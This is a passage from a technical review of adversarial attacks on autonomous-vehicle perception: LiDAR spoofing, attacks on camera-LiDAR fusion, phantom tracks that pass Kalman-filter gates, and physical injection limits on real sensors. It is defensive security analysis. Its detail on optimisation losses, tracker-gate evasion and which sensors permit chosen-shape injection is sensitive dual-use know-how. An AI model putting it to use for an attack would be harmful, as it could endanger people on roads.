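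Adding points can also hide a real car. At a range of 35 metres, Hallyburton and colleagues could make every detector except EPNet miss half of the target cars by placing the cluster at a suitable distance. This is again the share of cars for which at least one combination worked. For Frustum PointNet, these misses aren't a separate weakness from the false positives, because each displaced box counts as both a false positive and a false negative. The researchers focused on false positives for the rest of the study because these were more frequent and easier to repeat.

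In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) hid cars from MVX-Net without altering the camera image. They added false points above the target car, in a space 3.6 metres long, 3.6 metres wide and 1 metre high. MVX-Net uses point-level fusion, though they call it feature-level.

The attack requires full access to the detector. It starts with points at random positions and then changes their distance from the sensor so as to minimise

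L = Σ IoU(g, b) · log c

where g is the true box of the target, b is a candidate box that overlaps it, and c is the detector's confidence in that candidate. The logarithm becomes more negative as c approaches zero, so a low value of L means that the detector has little confidence in the boxes that best fit the car. The sum includes only candidates with an IoU and a confidence above 0.1. Yang and colleagues kept each point's direction fixed, so that every false point stayed on its own laser ray.

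In a test on 100 KITTI cars, MVX-Net missed 39% of the cars when 20 false points were added and 99% when 200 were added. The miss rate rose more slowly after about 100 points. In another test of 1,016 cars that MVX-Net had detected with high confidence, distant cars were easier to hide than near ones, presumably because they had fewer real points.

These rates also include repeated attempts. The program checks the detector's output after every adjustment and stops as soon as the car disappears, and it may start again from new random positions if a search fails. A success therefore means the search found a cluster that hides this car in this scan. An attacker without access to the detector couldn't run the search, and the rates don't measure whether the same points would keep hiding the car as it moves.

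The points are also above the car and not in line with it, so most would project onto the background. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a fusion detector can miss a car even when the image shows it clearly and unaltered.

### Newer fusion detectors

More recent designs don't obviously remove the weakness. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes the fusion detector TransFusion as relying heavily on LiDAR features to propose regions, with the image only as an auxiliary input. TransFusion's accuracy fell considerably in tests with restricted LiDAR data, and BEVFusion, another fusion detector, also struggled without LiDAR. If LiDAR points determine which regions a detector considers, a false cluster can create a candidate object, and in a frustum attack the image would be consistent with it. This is an inference from the design, because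 the experiments removed LiDAR data and did not add false points.

LoGoNet, a 2023 fusion detector, accepted 37% of the largest phantoms fixed to the road in ATLAS, even though Zhang and colleagues chose the positions without regard to the image. Three older fusion detectors accepted only 5% in naive injection. The tests differ in dataset, distance and cluster size, so they don't prove that LoGoNet is weaker, but they suggest that the older result doesn't apply to fusion in general.

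Two studies from 2026 sound similar but don't test aligned clusters against an unaltered image. You et al. call their method a "frustum attack", but it hides objects from detectors that don't use a camera. Khan and Hasan align false points with an object they also insert into the image.

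## What happens when a false object appears in both the image and the point cloud?

A camera can expose a false cluster if the image shows an empty road. Two papers from April 2026 propose removing this protection by adding a false object to the image as well. In what Khan and Hasan call coordinated spoofing, a picture of a pedestrian or car appears in the image exactly where the false LiDAR points project. The frustum attack must place its false points in front of or behind a real object, but coordinated spoofing could make a false object appear on an empty road. Khan and colleagues found that only seven of the 48 studies in their survey attacked systems that combine sensors.

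Khan and Hasan fooled a detector in 342 of 400 edited scenes. However, the detector they name, PointPillars, normally uses only LiDAR, so the result doesn't show whether the false image made any difference.

### The argument about point-level fusion

Suppose an attacker wants a car to detect the false pedestrian from the earlier example, 25 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left. The attacker adds about 67 false points at that position, uses the calibration to find the matching pixels, and makes the camera record a pedestrian 17 pixels wide and 49 tall there. Point-level fusion then attaches the features of the false pedestrian's pixels to the false points.

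Vora, Lang and colleagues (2019), in *PointPainting*, developed one of the two fusion designs that Khan and Hasan cite. On KITTI, an image network gives every pixel four scores, for car, pedestrian, cyclist and background, and the system appends them to each LiDAR point. A false point with the values (25, 2, −0.8, 0.3) for position and intensity might become

(25, 2, −0.8, 0.3, 0.02, 0.93, 0.03, 0.02)

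where 0.93 is the pedestrian score. If the image showed only road, the last number, for background, would be close to 1 instead.

Khan and Hasan conclude that the combined features are "mathematically indistinguishable from a real object" and force the detector to report one. Their argument supports only the weaker conclusion that each false point gets the scores that a point on a real pedestrian would get. The detector works with groups of points, and the group can still differ from the points on a real pedestrian. For example, they leave the real points behind their cluster in place, so points on a wall behind the false pedestrian would get high pedestrian scores too.

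Image scores alone don't determine whether the detector reports an object. In one of Vora and colleagues' scenes, a wall behind some real pedestrians also received pedestrian scores, but the detector reported no pedestrians at the wall. In another, wrong scores led it to report two cyclists that didn't exist.

### Calibration and timing

The argument depends on the false points landing on the false image. Khan and Hasan align the two exactly, but an attacker whose calibration was off by 0.5° would put about a third of the points beside the pedestrian in the example.

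The two false signals must also arrive close enough in time for the system to combine them, because the car's own movement turns a delay into an error in position. KITTI's LiDAR takes about 100 milliseconds per scan, and cameras typically record 10 to 30 images a second. Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker can align the signals to within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds.

The size of that error depends on how the car is moving. At 10 metres per second on a straight road, the car covers half a metre in 50 milliseconds, which shifts the pedestrian by only about one pixel. If the car is turning at 20° per second, as it might at a junction, the same delay causes an error of 1°, or 12.6 pixels, which is nearly three quarters of the pedestrian's width.

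### The 400 scenes

Khan and Hasan inserted a car into 200 KITTI scenes and a pedestrian into another 200, editing both the image and the scan. They placed each object at a random plausible position 20 to 40 metres ahead. An insertion counted as a success if the detector reported the right class with a confidence above 0.5 and the detection overlapped the intended position. They did not state a minimum overlap.

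| Result | False cars | False pedestrians | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 176 of 200 | 166 of 200 | 342 of 400 |
| Success rate | 88.0% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Mean confidence | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Median confidence | 0.79 | 0.56 | Not given |

Khan and Hasan attribute the higher rate for cars to their denser clusters. The gap may just be chance, though. The standard error of the difference between two success rates is

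√(0.88 × 0.12/200 + 0.83 × 0.17/200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the five-point gap therefore runs from about −2 to +12 points. If cars and pedestrians were equally easy to fake, a gap at least this large would still occur in about 16% of such experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of five points, Khan and Hasan would have needed about 770 scenes for each class.

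The difference in confidence is too large to be due to chance. But the averages include only successful attempts, so every score in them is above 0.5. Half of the detected pedestrians scored 0.56 or less. If the software required a confidence above 0.56, at most 83 of the 200 false pedestrians would pass, or about 42%. Khan and Hasan describe the pedestrian scores as high, with a strong peak around 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 0.56.

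Khan and colleagues report results for one scene and give no success rate. The detector gave the false pedestrian a confidence of 0.74 and a real car 0.43, so the car would have fallen below the 0.5 threshold used in the larger experiment. They attribute the car's low score to its distance.

That example points to a missing baseline, which is how often the same detector finds real cars and pedestrians 20 to 40 metres away. If it finds 88% of real cars, it detected the false ones as often as real ones. If it finds 99%, it rejected some false cars that it would have accepted had they been real.

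The source of the false objects may also have helped the attack. Khan and Hasan took them from KITTI training scenes, and developers often train PointPillars by pasting objects from those scenes into other scans. The detector may therefore have learned to report some of the same objects. The training of some fusion detectors resembles the attack even more closely. *MLF-DET* (2023) describes how an earlier method, PointAugmenting, pastes both an object's points and its image patch into a training scene.

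### Did the detector use the image?

The original PointPillars design by Lang and colleagues has no image input. However, Khan and Hasan describe their target as a pre-trained early-fusion pipeline that uses PointPillars, and Khan and colleagues describe theirs as a PointPillars fusion model.

Vora and colleagues built a fusion version, Painted PointPillars, which adds the four image scores to the nine numbers that normally describe each point, for a total of 13. Its first layer is therefore a different size, and the detector has to be trained on points that include the scores. An ordinary pre-trained PointPillars can't accept them. Neither of the 2026 papers names an image network that could have supplied the scores or describes retraining the detector.

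One of Khan and Hasan's figures also suggests that the added points alone may have been enough to cause a false detection. It shows the detector reporting a false pedestrian after they added the cluster, next to a camera view labelled as unmodified. But the figure doesn't establish which image, if any, the detector received.

If the detector was ordinary PointPillars, the false image had no effect, and the 85.5% success rate came from LiDAR spoofing alone. That would not be surprising, since Sun and colleagues fooled PointPillars about as often without altering the camera data, although their clusters were closer to the car.

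Even if the detector did use the image, the success rate doesn't show how much the image contributed. If the cluster alone would have succeeded in 85% of the scenes, the false image added half a percentage point. If the cluster alone would have succeeded in 5%, the image added 80 points. That 5% is about the most that Hallyburton and colleagues generally found when they tested naive injection against three fusion detectors.

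### How much the image could matter

Vora and colleagues' results suggest that adding a false image would help an attacker more in faking a pedestrian than in faking a car. Adding image scores to PointPillars raised its bird's-eye-view average precision on KITTI at moderate difficulty by 4.57 percentage points for pedestrians but only 0.08 for cars. They explain that a pedestrian and a pole 25 metres away look much the same in a point cloud but are easy to tell apart in an image.

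These figures don't rule out a large effect for cars, because they measure how much the image helps with real objects, on which the two sensors usually agree. A detector that gains little from this agreement could still reject a cluster with high background scores. In a separate experiment on nuScenes, Vora and colleagues replaced the image network's scores with labels from the annotated 3D boxes, and the detector's mAP rose by 27 points. A point-level detector can evidently make heavy use of reliable labels.

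The other design Khan and Hasan cite, *MVX-Net* (Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel, 2019), combines image and LiDAR data either for each point or for each voxel. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) tested MVX-Net with outdated data from one sensor at a time. A LiDAR scan one frame old reduced its mAP for cars from 84.1 to 9.7, while images up to five frames old made almost no difference. For BEVFusion, an image one frame old reduced the mAP for cars by 7.4%, and an old scan by 65.6%.

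This fits a common view, also described in *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023), that the camera is the less important input in 3D fusion detectors. But the test exaggerates the difference. Given an old scan, the detector puts boxes where the cars used to be, and these count as errors. An old image can still show a car close to its current position, so it may help the detector recognise the car. The test also contains no false objects, so it can't show how MVX-Net would treat a cluster on an empty road.

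Fusion detectors have a good reason to accept some objects on the evidence of one sensor. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a LiDAR-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes. About a third of the real objects 10 to 50 metres away appeared in only one detector's output. A system that always required agreement would risk missing those objects. Cao and colleagues also point out that a fusion network learns how much weight to give each sensor, and that engineers can't check the learned weights before deployment. An experimenter therefore has to measure the camera's contribution for each fusion detector.

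### A test that would separate the effects

The experiment needs a detector that demonstrably uses the image, such as Painted PointPillars, and four versions of each scene:

| Version | Image | LiDAR scan | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster alone | Unaltered | False cluster | How often false points are enough |
| Patch alone | False object | Unaltered | How often a false image is enough |
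| Aligned pair | False object | False cluster in line with it | The full attack |
| Misaligned pair | False object moved sideways | The same false cluster | The effect of both edits when they don't match |

Subtracting the rate for the cluster alone from the rate for the aligned pair gives the total benefit of adding the patch. Subtracting the rate for the misaligned pair instead gives the benefit of matching positions, which the two papers were meant to demonstrate. The experimenter should use the same 400 scenes, objects and positions throughout, and run the detector on the unedited scenes to find detections that were already there.

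The patch alone might produce a false pedestrian at the wrong distance. With no false points at 25 metres, the pedestrian scores attach to real points farther away, perhaps on the wall at 40 metres. The experimenter should therefore record false pedestrians at any distance in line with the patch.

Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, ran a similar comparison for hiding cars. They rendered a small object on the roofs of cars in KITTI and optimised its shape to mislead the LiDAR part of the detector, its colours to mislead the camera part, or both. A plain grey sphere served as the control. The table shows the share of detected cars that disappeared:

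| Optimised for | Frustum PointNet | EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (grey sphere) | 24.4% | 5.5% |
| LiDAR | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| Camera | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Both | 55.6% | 63.2% |

The full attack had similar success rates against EPNet and Frustum PointNet, but for different reasons. Optimising only for LiDAR had almost no effect on EPNet and a clear effect on Frustum PointNet. The full attack also gained more than the LiDAR and camera gains added together. On EPNet, the separate gains over the sphere add up to 43.7 percentage points, while the full attack gained 57.7. On Frustum PointNet, the full attack exceeded the sum of the separate gains by only about 3 points.

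Part of EPNet's extra 14 points may come from optimising shape and colour together, and hiding a real car differs from creating a false one. Still, if Abdelfattah and colleagues had published only the last row, readers could not have known that EPNet was vulnerable mainly through the camera.

### How far apart can the two false objects be?

Testing several amounts of misalignment between the patch and the cluster would show how accurately an attacker has to align them. It is best to move the patch sideways or vertically and leave the cluster in place, so that the LiDAR data stay identical and any change in the result must come from the image. Moving the cluster nearer or farther along the camera's line of sight wouldn't misalign them, because its points would still project onto the patch.

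The same angle matters more for a narrow object. With the example camera, a pedestrian 25 metres away is 17 pixels wide, and the rear of a car is 52. If the points are evenly spread, this share of them still lands on the patch:

| Misalignment | Shift in image | Pedestrian | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 pixels | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5° | 6 pixels | 64% | 88% |
| 1° | 13 pixels | 27% | 76% |
| 2° | 25 pixels | 0% | 52% |
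| 4° | 50 pixels | 0% | 3% |

If agreement matters, the success rate should fall towards the rate for the cluster alone as the shift grows. If the two rates are already the same at zero shift, the patch isn't contributing.

Researchers already run such tests with real objects to measure how poor calibration affects detectors. *MambaFusion* (2026) rotated the camera's assumed position by up to 2°. At 0.5°, the detector kept 96.7% of its original performance without a module designed to correct misalignment, and 98.1% with it. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that errors in rotation and position lowered the detector TransFusion's score by less than one percentage point on average.

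TransFusion tolerates such errors partly because it uses the calibration only to find the approximate place in the image, then searches the surroundings for relevant features (*TransFusion*, 2022). In the same study, it was more robust to a calibration error than a version that attached image features to LiDAR features point by point. This search might also help an attacker whose two false objects don't quite line up. The four-condition test should therefore include TransFusion as well as Painted PointPillars.

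A cascaded detector such as Frustum PointNet would be a useful comparison, because its 3D network would not normally process the cluster unless the false object also appeared in the image.

### From edited data to real sensors

Khan and colleagues say they don't claim the attack would work from end to end in the physical world. They assume an attacker could use projected light to create a false object in the camera image while injecting false LiDAR points, and they simulated only the intended results. They say they left out, among other things, the weakening and blurring of light in the air, overloaded camera pixels, the infrared-blocking filters in car cameras, and the timing of the false LiDAR pulses. Khan and Hasan add sunlight, surface reflectivity, sensor noise, and the difficulty of keeping both signals aligned while the car moves.

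The image patches are also probably more convincing than projected light would be, because they come from photographs of real objects and are scaled to suit the distance. Khan and colleagues also matched the patches' brightness to the scene. They justify using patches instead of projected light by arguing that the two are equivalent if both make a camera detector report an object with sufficient confidence.

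Late fusion uses only the camera detector's boxes, so a box around the false object can be enough to fool it, but point-level fusion uses features from individual pixels. A faint or distorted pattern might make a 2D detector draw a box around a false pedestrian even though many pixels inside the box have high background scores, which the false LiDAR points would then receive. An experimenter could test this on recorded data by blurring and fading the pattern until the 2D detector barely recognises it, then checking how often the fusion detector still reports the false object.

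## Does a false detection survive tracking and change how the car drives?

A single false detection rarely changes how a car drives, because the software tracks each object from scan to scan and ignores detections that don't fit the object's expected movement. A series of false detections that moves like a real vehicle can pass this check. False objects have triggered emergency braking in simulations and stopped a real test car at low speed. The success rates of detector tests such as ATLAS don't measure whether false objects survive tracking, because they count false boxes scan by scan.

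### How a tracker accepts or rejects a detection

The program that follows objects is called a tracker. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, the trackers in Apollo and two other open-source driving systems, Autoware and OpenPilot, use variations on the Kalman filter. This filter stores an estimate of an object's position and motion, and the uncertainty of that estimate. For every new scan, it predicts where the object should be, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the detection.

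Suppose a tracker predicts that a car will be 25 metres ahead. The prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the detector's measurements have one of 0.4 metres. The difference between the two should then have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5 metres. If the detection is d metres from the prediction, the tracker calculates

g = (d/0.5)²

For real detections with normally distributed errors, g follows a chi-squared distribution, and 99% of its values are below 6.63. A tracker with a 99% chi-squared gate rejects any detection with a higher g, which here means one more than 1.29 metres from the prediction. In two or three dimensions, the threshold is higher and the formula becomes g = zᵀQ⁻¹z, where z is the difference in position and Q is its covariance matrix.

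If false points suddenly make the car appear at 32 metres, g is 196 and the tracker rejects the detection. It then keeps predicting the car's position for a while without a measurement, so one misplaced detection does little harm.

If the car appears only 1.2 metres too far away, g is 5.76 and the tracker accepts the detection. The filter then moves its position estimate by 36% (0.3²/0.5²) of the difference, or 0.43 metres. It also raises its estimate of the car's speed, so it predicts that the car will be farther away in the next scan. The next false detection can then be farther away too.

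The gate widens as the tracker's uncertainty grows. If several scans without an accepted detection raised the standard deviation to 2 metres, the gate would accept detections up to 5.2 metres from the prediction. A tracker paired with Frustum PointNet could therefore be vulnerable, because it gets no correct detections while a frustum attack displaces the car's box.

A false detection on an empty road matches no existing track, so the tracker has to start a new one. Trackers commonly wait for several consistent detections before reporting a new object.

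### A false car at an intersection

Hallyburton and colleagues tested whether a series of false clusters could pass a 99% gate. They combined Frustum PointNet with a Kalman filter that estimates position, velocity and acceleration, and gave it five detections a second. They limited the attacker to 65 false points per scan and did not force the detector or the tracker to accept them. (Their printed formula for the gate has the inequality reversed. Taken literally, it would reject 99% of real detections, so it is presumably a misprint.)

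In the first study, the cars started at rest at a large intersection, with the target car 35 metres away. Over two seconds, the researchers inserted ten clusters behind the target, at distances that made a car seem to accelerate towards the vehicle under attack. Frustum PointNet detected eight of the ten as a car in positions that the tracker accepted. Extending the resulting track into the future gave a predicted collision in just over one second.

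The false car approached along the line of sight to the real one, so its predicted path passed through the real car's position. Frustum PointNet reported only one of the two cars, which hid this contradiction. With a detector such as AVOD, software could compare both cars' paths and might detect that one car would have to drive through the other. The study doesn't test this because it uses a separate tracker for each frustum.

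### A real car that seems to pull away

The second study models adaptive cruise control on a motorway at about 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The tracker had followed the vehicle ahead long enough to estimate its position precisely, so the gate would have rejected a sudden jump. Hallyburton and colleagues instead moved the false points a little farther away in each of five scans over one second. The tracker accepted the change, and the vehicle ahead appeared to accelerate away, although it was still travelling at the same speed as the car behind.

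They conclude that the cruise control would speed up and bring the car dangerously close to the vehicle in front, but they didn't simulate the cruise control. One second of false data would have little effect. If the car accelerated at 1 metre per second squared in response, it would close the gap by only half a metre in that second. The attacker would have to continue for longer, or the tracker would have to keep rejecting the real vehicle afterwards. The second seems less likely, because the false detections also made the track much less certain, which widens the gate.

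Each study covers one chosen scene, so the results show that false tracks are possible but not how often an attacker would succeed.

### Emergency braking in Apollo

Hallyburton and colleagues also tested the complete Apollo software in the LGSVL driving simulator. The car followed a target vehicle that hid the attacker's vehicle ahead of it. At first, Apollo detected only the target. When the false points appeared between the target and the car, Apollo reported a nearby object, and the car braked hard and stopped in its lane.

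The researchers couldn't edit the sensor data while the simulator was running, so they recorded a normal drive, added the false points to the recording, ran Apollo on it, and then replayed Apollo's control commands in the simulator.

The test was open-loop, meaning the car's reactions didn't change what its sensors measured next. After Apollo began to brake, it still received data from a drive in which the car hadn't braked. The researchers justify the method by noting that the control commands in the normal and attacked runs matched until emergency braking began. The test is therefore good evidence that the false object triggered the braking, but weaker evidence about what the car would have done next. In a live test, the distance to the false object would have changed as the car slowed, and Apollo might have released the brakes.

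They had also planned to place points behind the target, where detectors are more vulnerable, but Apollo could hardly perform evasive manoeuvres. It barely reacted even when they gave it perfect object positions and drove a simulated car straight at it. This version of Apollo might therefore not react to a false track like the one at the intersection because, worryingly, it wouldn't react to a real car on the same course either.

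### Do detectors that use several scans filter out phantoms?

Some detectors use earlier scans, so they could in principle reject an object that appears suddenly, even before tracking begins. In ATLAS, Zhang and colleagues followed four such detectors scan by scan, from the start of an attack until its effects had faded. Their detailed figures are for attacks that remove points.

For CenterPoint-4f, which merges four scans, and removal across a 40° sector, the success rates were approximately:

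| Current scan | Three earlier scans | Real vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 0% |
| Altered | Unaltered | 47% |
| Altered | Altered | 90% |
| Unaltered | Altered | 15% |

PTT, which uses boxes from 32 scans, missed about 85% of the vehicles at the end of the attack. After one unaltered scan, it missed only about 10%, even though the other 31 sets of boxes still came from altered scans.

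Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely mainly on the current scan and use the earlier ones for refinement. The current scan clearly has the largest effect, but they understate the role of the earlier ones. Altering those scans raised the success rate from 47% to 90%, an increase they describe as marginal. The quick recovery is also partly specific to removal attacks, because the first unaltered scan contains the real vehicle's points again.

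The paper's appendix describes the same pattern for injection, though its text gives no rates. Success peaks at the end of the attack, then falls steadily as unaltered scans replace the altered ones, and the detectors' confidence in the phantoms falls too. The peak at the end suggests that earlier false points help support the phantom. However, in the datasets where the phantom is on the road, its distance from the car also changes during the attack, which may affect when success peaks.

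An attacker would have to keep injecting points, because the false detection soon disappears when the injection stops. But there is little evidence that these detectors protect the car by using earlier scans to confirm an object before reporting it.

### What has to happen between a false box and a crash

Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 121 papers for their 2025 survey of sensor attacks and drew up rules for when an error passes from one part of the driving software to the next. For a LiDAR phantom, the main conditions are:

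| Stage | Condition for the error to continue | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | The false LiDAR data outweigh the camera data | The image shows an empty road |
| Tracking | The error changes over time and appears in several scans, though not necessarily all | The position jumps too far |
| Prediction | The changing error appears reliably in every scan | The software smooths the path or makes no prediction |
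| Planning and braking | The car is moving, and the phantom is close to its path or seems about to be | The phantom stays far away or in another lane |

A phantom can cause braking in two ways. It can appear directly in front of the car, where it needs no predicted movement but must persist long enough for the software to treat it as an obstacle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this difficult at very close range with current equipment. A phantom can also appear farther away and move so that the software predicts a collision. The intersection study used this method, which avoids the need for a close phantom but requires the false positions to stay consistent over many scans.

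By their rules, an attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of scans isn't reliable enough to affect prediction directly, although a tracker may fill the gaps. The highest rate for phantoms in ATLAS was 54%. But this could mean either that the detector reports every phantom about half the time, or that it reports the same half of the phantoms in every scan and never reports the others. In the second case, the reported phantoms would meet the 90% threshold. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by recording the longest unbroken run of detections for each phantom.

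The effect on driving also depends on the details of the software. Apollo smooths the paths of objects before it predicts their movement, and it may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. A small shift in a parked car's position might therefore mislead a prediction network in a laboratory test but have no effect in Apollo. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested with sensor fusion.

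The researchers based these rules on their reading of the literature, and the 90% limit is a convention rather than a measured threshold. Of the fifteen specialists who reviewed the method, at least 90% rated its account of the attacks correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how it represents uncertainty.

### Closed-loop tests

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, added false clusters to a car's LiDAR data while it drove in the simulator CARLA. They based the clusters on measured mirror reflections. As the car approached a T-junction, it detected the points as an obstacle and braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about one second, and the car behind ran into it. The same happened in all three reported configurations, with about 200, 55 and 25 false points.

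The collision depends partly on the second car. If it braked as hard as the first car but one second later, it would need a gap of about 7 metres to avoid the crash at 25 km/h. The main account of the simulation doesn't name the 3D detector that processed the points, so the 25-point result is hard to compare with the tests on PointPillars or Apollo.

Yahia and colleagues then let a real car drive itself at 8 km/h using Autoware with CenterPoint, the detector that detected the fewest of the largest phantoms in ATLAS. In every successful trial, the car stopped for a phantom created by mirrors. It stopped abruptly during a turn when the phantom appeared late, and well before the turn when the phantom appeared early. The false echoes therefore affected the whole system, from the sensor to the brakes, though the trials showed this only at parking speed.

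Falsifying a real vehicle's position can also change how a car drives. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes CARLA tests of cars that share perception data, so a false position can come from another car instead of the car's own LiDAR. Shifting a vehicle's reported position from the next lane into the car's own lane caused unnecessary braking on 9 of 12 roads. On average, the car lost 11.7 km/h, or 52% of its speed, within one second. Shifting a stopped vehicle's reported position out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before impact.

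These errors resemble the translation outcome of a frustum attack, but they don't show that injected points would produce the same shifts. The samples are also small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 43% to 95% for unnecessary braking and 12% to 74% for delayed braking.

In a much larger experiment, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) bypassed the sensors and changed the list of objects that the driving software received as a simulated car crossed a street with five approaching vehicles. The team ran 8,695 simulations without added errors and 9,661 with them. Phantom vehicles multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.23, and missed vehicles multiplied them by 5.20. The normal collision rate was a little over 1%, so these increases correspond to rates of about 3% and 6%.

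The scenario probably understates the danger of phantoms, because it has no following car that could cause a rear-end collision. The control software was also deliberately simple, and it chose a gap in traffic instead of following a road.

Across all six types of error in the experiment, intermittent errors raised the odds of a collision to 2.34 times the normal level, and permanent errors raised them to 3.86 times. The real difference is probably larger, because on average only about 18% of the runs in the permanent group contained an error. The program decided at random, once per run, whether a permanent error would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%. If the runs without an error had the normal collision rate, about one in five runs with a permanent error ended in a collision.

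The results for the distance between vehicles are less convincing. The average minimum distance fell from 8.62 metres to about 6.9 metres in the permanent group. If only 18% of those runs contained an error, the errors couldn't explain the whole drop, even if each one had reduced the distance to zero. Something else probably differed between the normal and altered runs, and it may have affected the collision rates too.

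## How much of this has been done to real sensors?

Researchers have used light to put thousands of false points into the output of real LiDAR sensors. In one test, a false wall stopped a self-driving car traveling at up to 15 km/h. But the most detailed false shapes come from stationary experiments with one older sensor. Researchers have injected only a plain wall at 60 km/h, using a method that doesn't work on many newer sensors because of how they vary their pulses.

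### From ten points to 16,000

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that Petit and colleagues injected 200 or more points in 2015, but only at distances beyond their spoofing device. Shin and colleagues injected at most ten points in 2017.

In 2019, Cao and colleagues could make false points appear at all 16 vertical angles of their sensor, across a strip 8° wide. If the pulses were 0.2° apart, the sensor measured in about 640 directions within that strip. Hallyburton and colleagues report that only about 60 points were stable in each scan. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues also give 60 in their text, but a figure in the same paper shows about 20.

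Sources also disagree about how many points researchers could inject in 2020. Sun and colleagues state that they could stably inject at most 200, while Zhang and colleagues report that Sun's team injected 140. The lower number is probably the size of the larger of the Sun team's two laboratory clusters.

According to Zhang and colleagues, *PLA-LiDAR* raised the number of injected points to 4,200 in 2023, and its replayed recordings of real objects produced false detection rates of 51% to 98% on PointPillars and SECOND. The survey *Navigating Threats* reports that the experimenters controlled the shape and position of the points and tested the attack with both vehicles moving at similar speeds.

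Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues then injected more than 6,000 points into the point cloud of a Velodyne VLP-16, in the shapes of letters, a car and a person. Cao's and Sun's teams had also used this 16-laser model.

The largest number of injected points comes from an attack that uses electromagnetic interference instead of light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) exposed five commercial sensors to this interference, which disturbs the electronics inside, and reported noisy points, false points, missing points and complete shutdown. Zhang and colleagues put the number of injected points at 16,000 but don't describe how the points were arranged, so the figure doesn't show that this attack can imitate a car better than the others.

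In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) reviewed the earlier physical experiments and found none in which the target moved faster than 5 km/h or was more than 15 metres away. They then injected a wall of about 1,000 points into the scans of a car passing at 60 km/h.

| Study | False points | Shape | Sensor | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
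| Shin and colleagues, 2017 | 10 | Narrow strip | VLP-16 | None |
| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | 60 | Limited control | VLP-16 | None |
| Sun and colleagues, 2020 | 200 | Some control, accuracy not measured | VLP-16 | None |
| *PLA-LiDAR*, 2023 | 4,200 | Recorded objects | Predictable scan pattern | Both vehicles at similar speeds |
| Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023 | Over 6,000 | Letters, a car, a person | VLP-16 | None |
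| Jin and colleagues, 2024 | 16,000 | Not stated with the count | Five commercial models | Not stated with the count |
| Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025 | About 1,000 | Plain wall | Older 32-laser model | Target at 60 km/h |

### What a point count means on a 16-laser sensor

The VLP-16 spreads its 16 lasers over 30°, so neighbouring rows of points are 2° apart. At 10 metres the rows are 35 centimetres apart, so a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears in only about five rows. An attacker therefore has to reproduce much less detail than on a sensor with 64 lasers.

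The same number of points can also fill less of a car on a finer sensor. With pulses 0.2° apart horizontally, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall would return about 220 points to a VLP-16 at 10 metres, so the 200 points available in 2020 could nearly fill it. With the finer vertical spacing of the earlier examples, 0.4°, it would return about 1,100. Sun and colleagues measured their 200-point limit on the VLP-16 and applied it to KITTI scans from a much finer sensor, where 200 points make a sparse car.

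More than 6,000 points would fill all 16 rows across at least 75°. This fits the statement in *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) that an attacker can replace nearly all the points within 80°. Nagata and colleagues used simple walls and corners to mislead software that estimates the vehicle's position, so they didn't need a detector to recognise the shape.

### Why one sensor allowed chosen shapes

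Simulations usually assume that an attacker can work out a pattern of points in advance and reproduce it on the sensor. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* calls this ability chosen-pattern injection. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested it on three older and six newer sensors, and found it feasible only on the VLP-16.

A comparison of the nine sensors in *Navigating Threats* suggests why. The VLP-16 is the only one that fires one laser at a time, on a fixed schedule, without marking its pulses. Five of the six newer sensors randomise their pulse timing, and the sixth uses pulse fingerprinting to recognise its own light.

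The other two older sensors have neither protection, but they fire two or eight lasers at once. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* explains that an attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers active at that moment record the same false pulse. The attacker therefore can't give each of those lasers a different distance. This limit matters little when faking a wall at a constant distance but a lot when faking a person or a car, which may be why attackers could inject walls but not chosen shapes into the larger older sensors.

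### Why removal survives when shapes do not

To put a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to send light that reaches the sensor at a particular moment after the sensor's own pulse. Older sensors fire in a fixed pattern, so the attacker can predict that moment. Newer designs that randomise the interval before each pulse prevent the attacker from predicting it.

Because r = ct/2, a timing error of only 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. If each point on the false rear of a car had a random error of that size, the points would form a cloud several metres deep instead of a surface. Hallyburton and colleagues chose their blurred slab partly to represent a noisy laser, but its 0.1-metre spread in depth corresponds to a timing error of less than a nanosecond.

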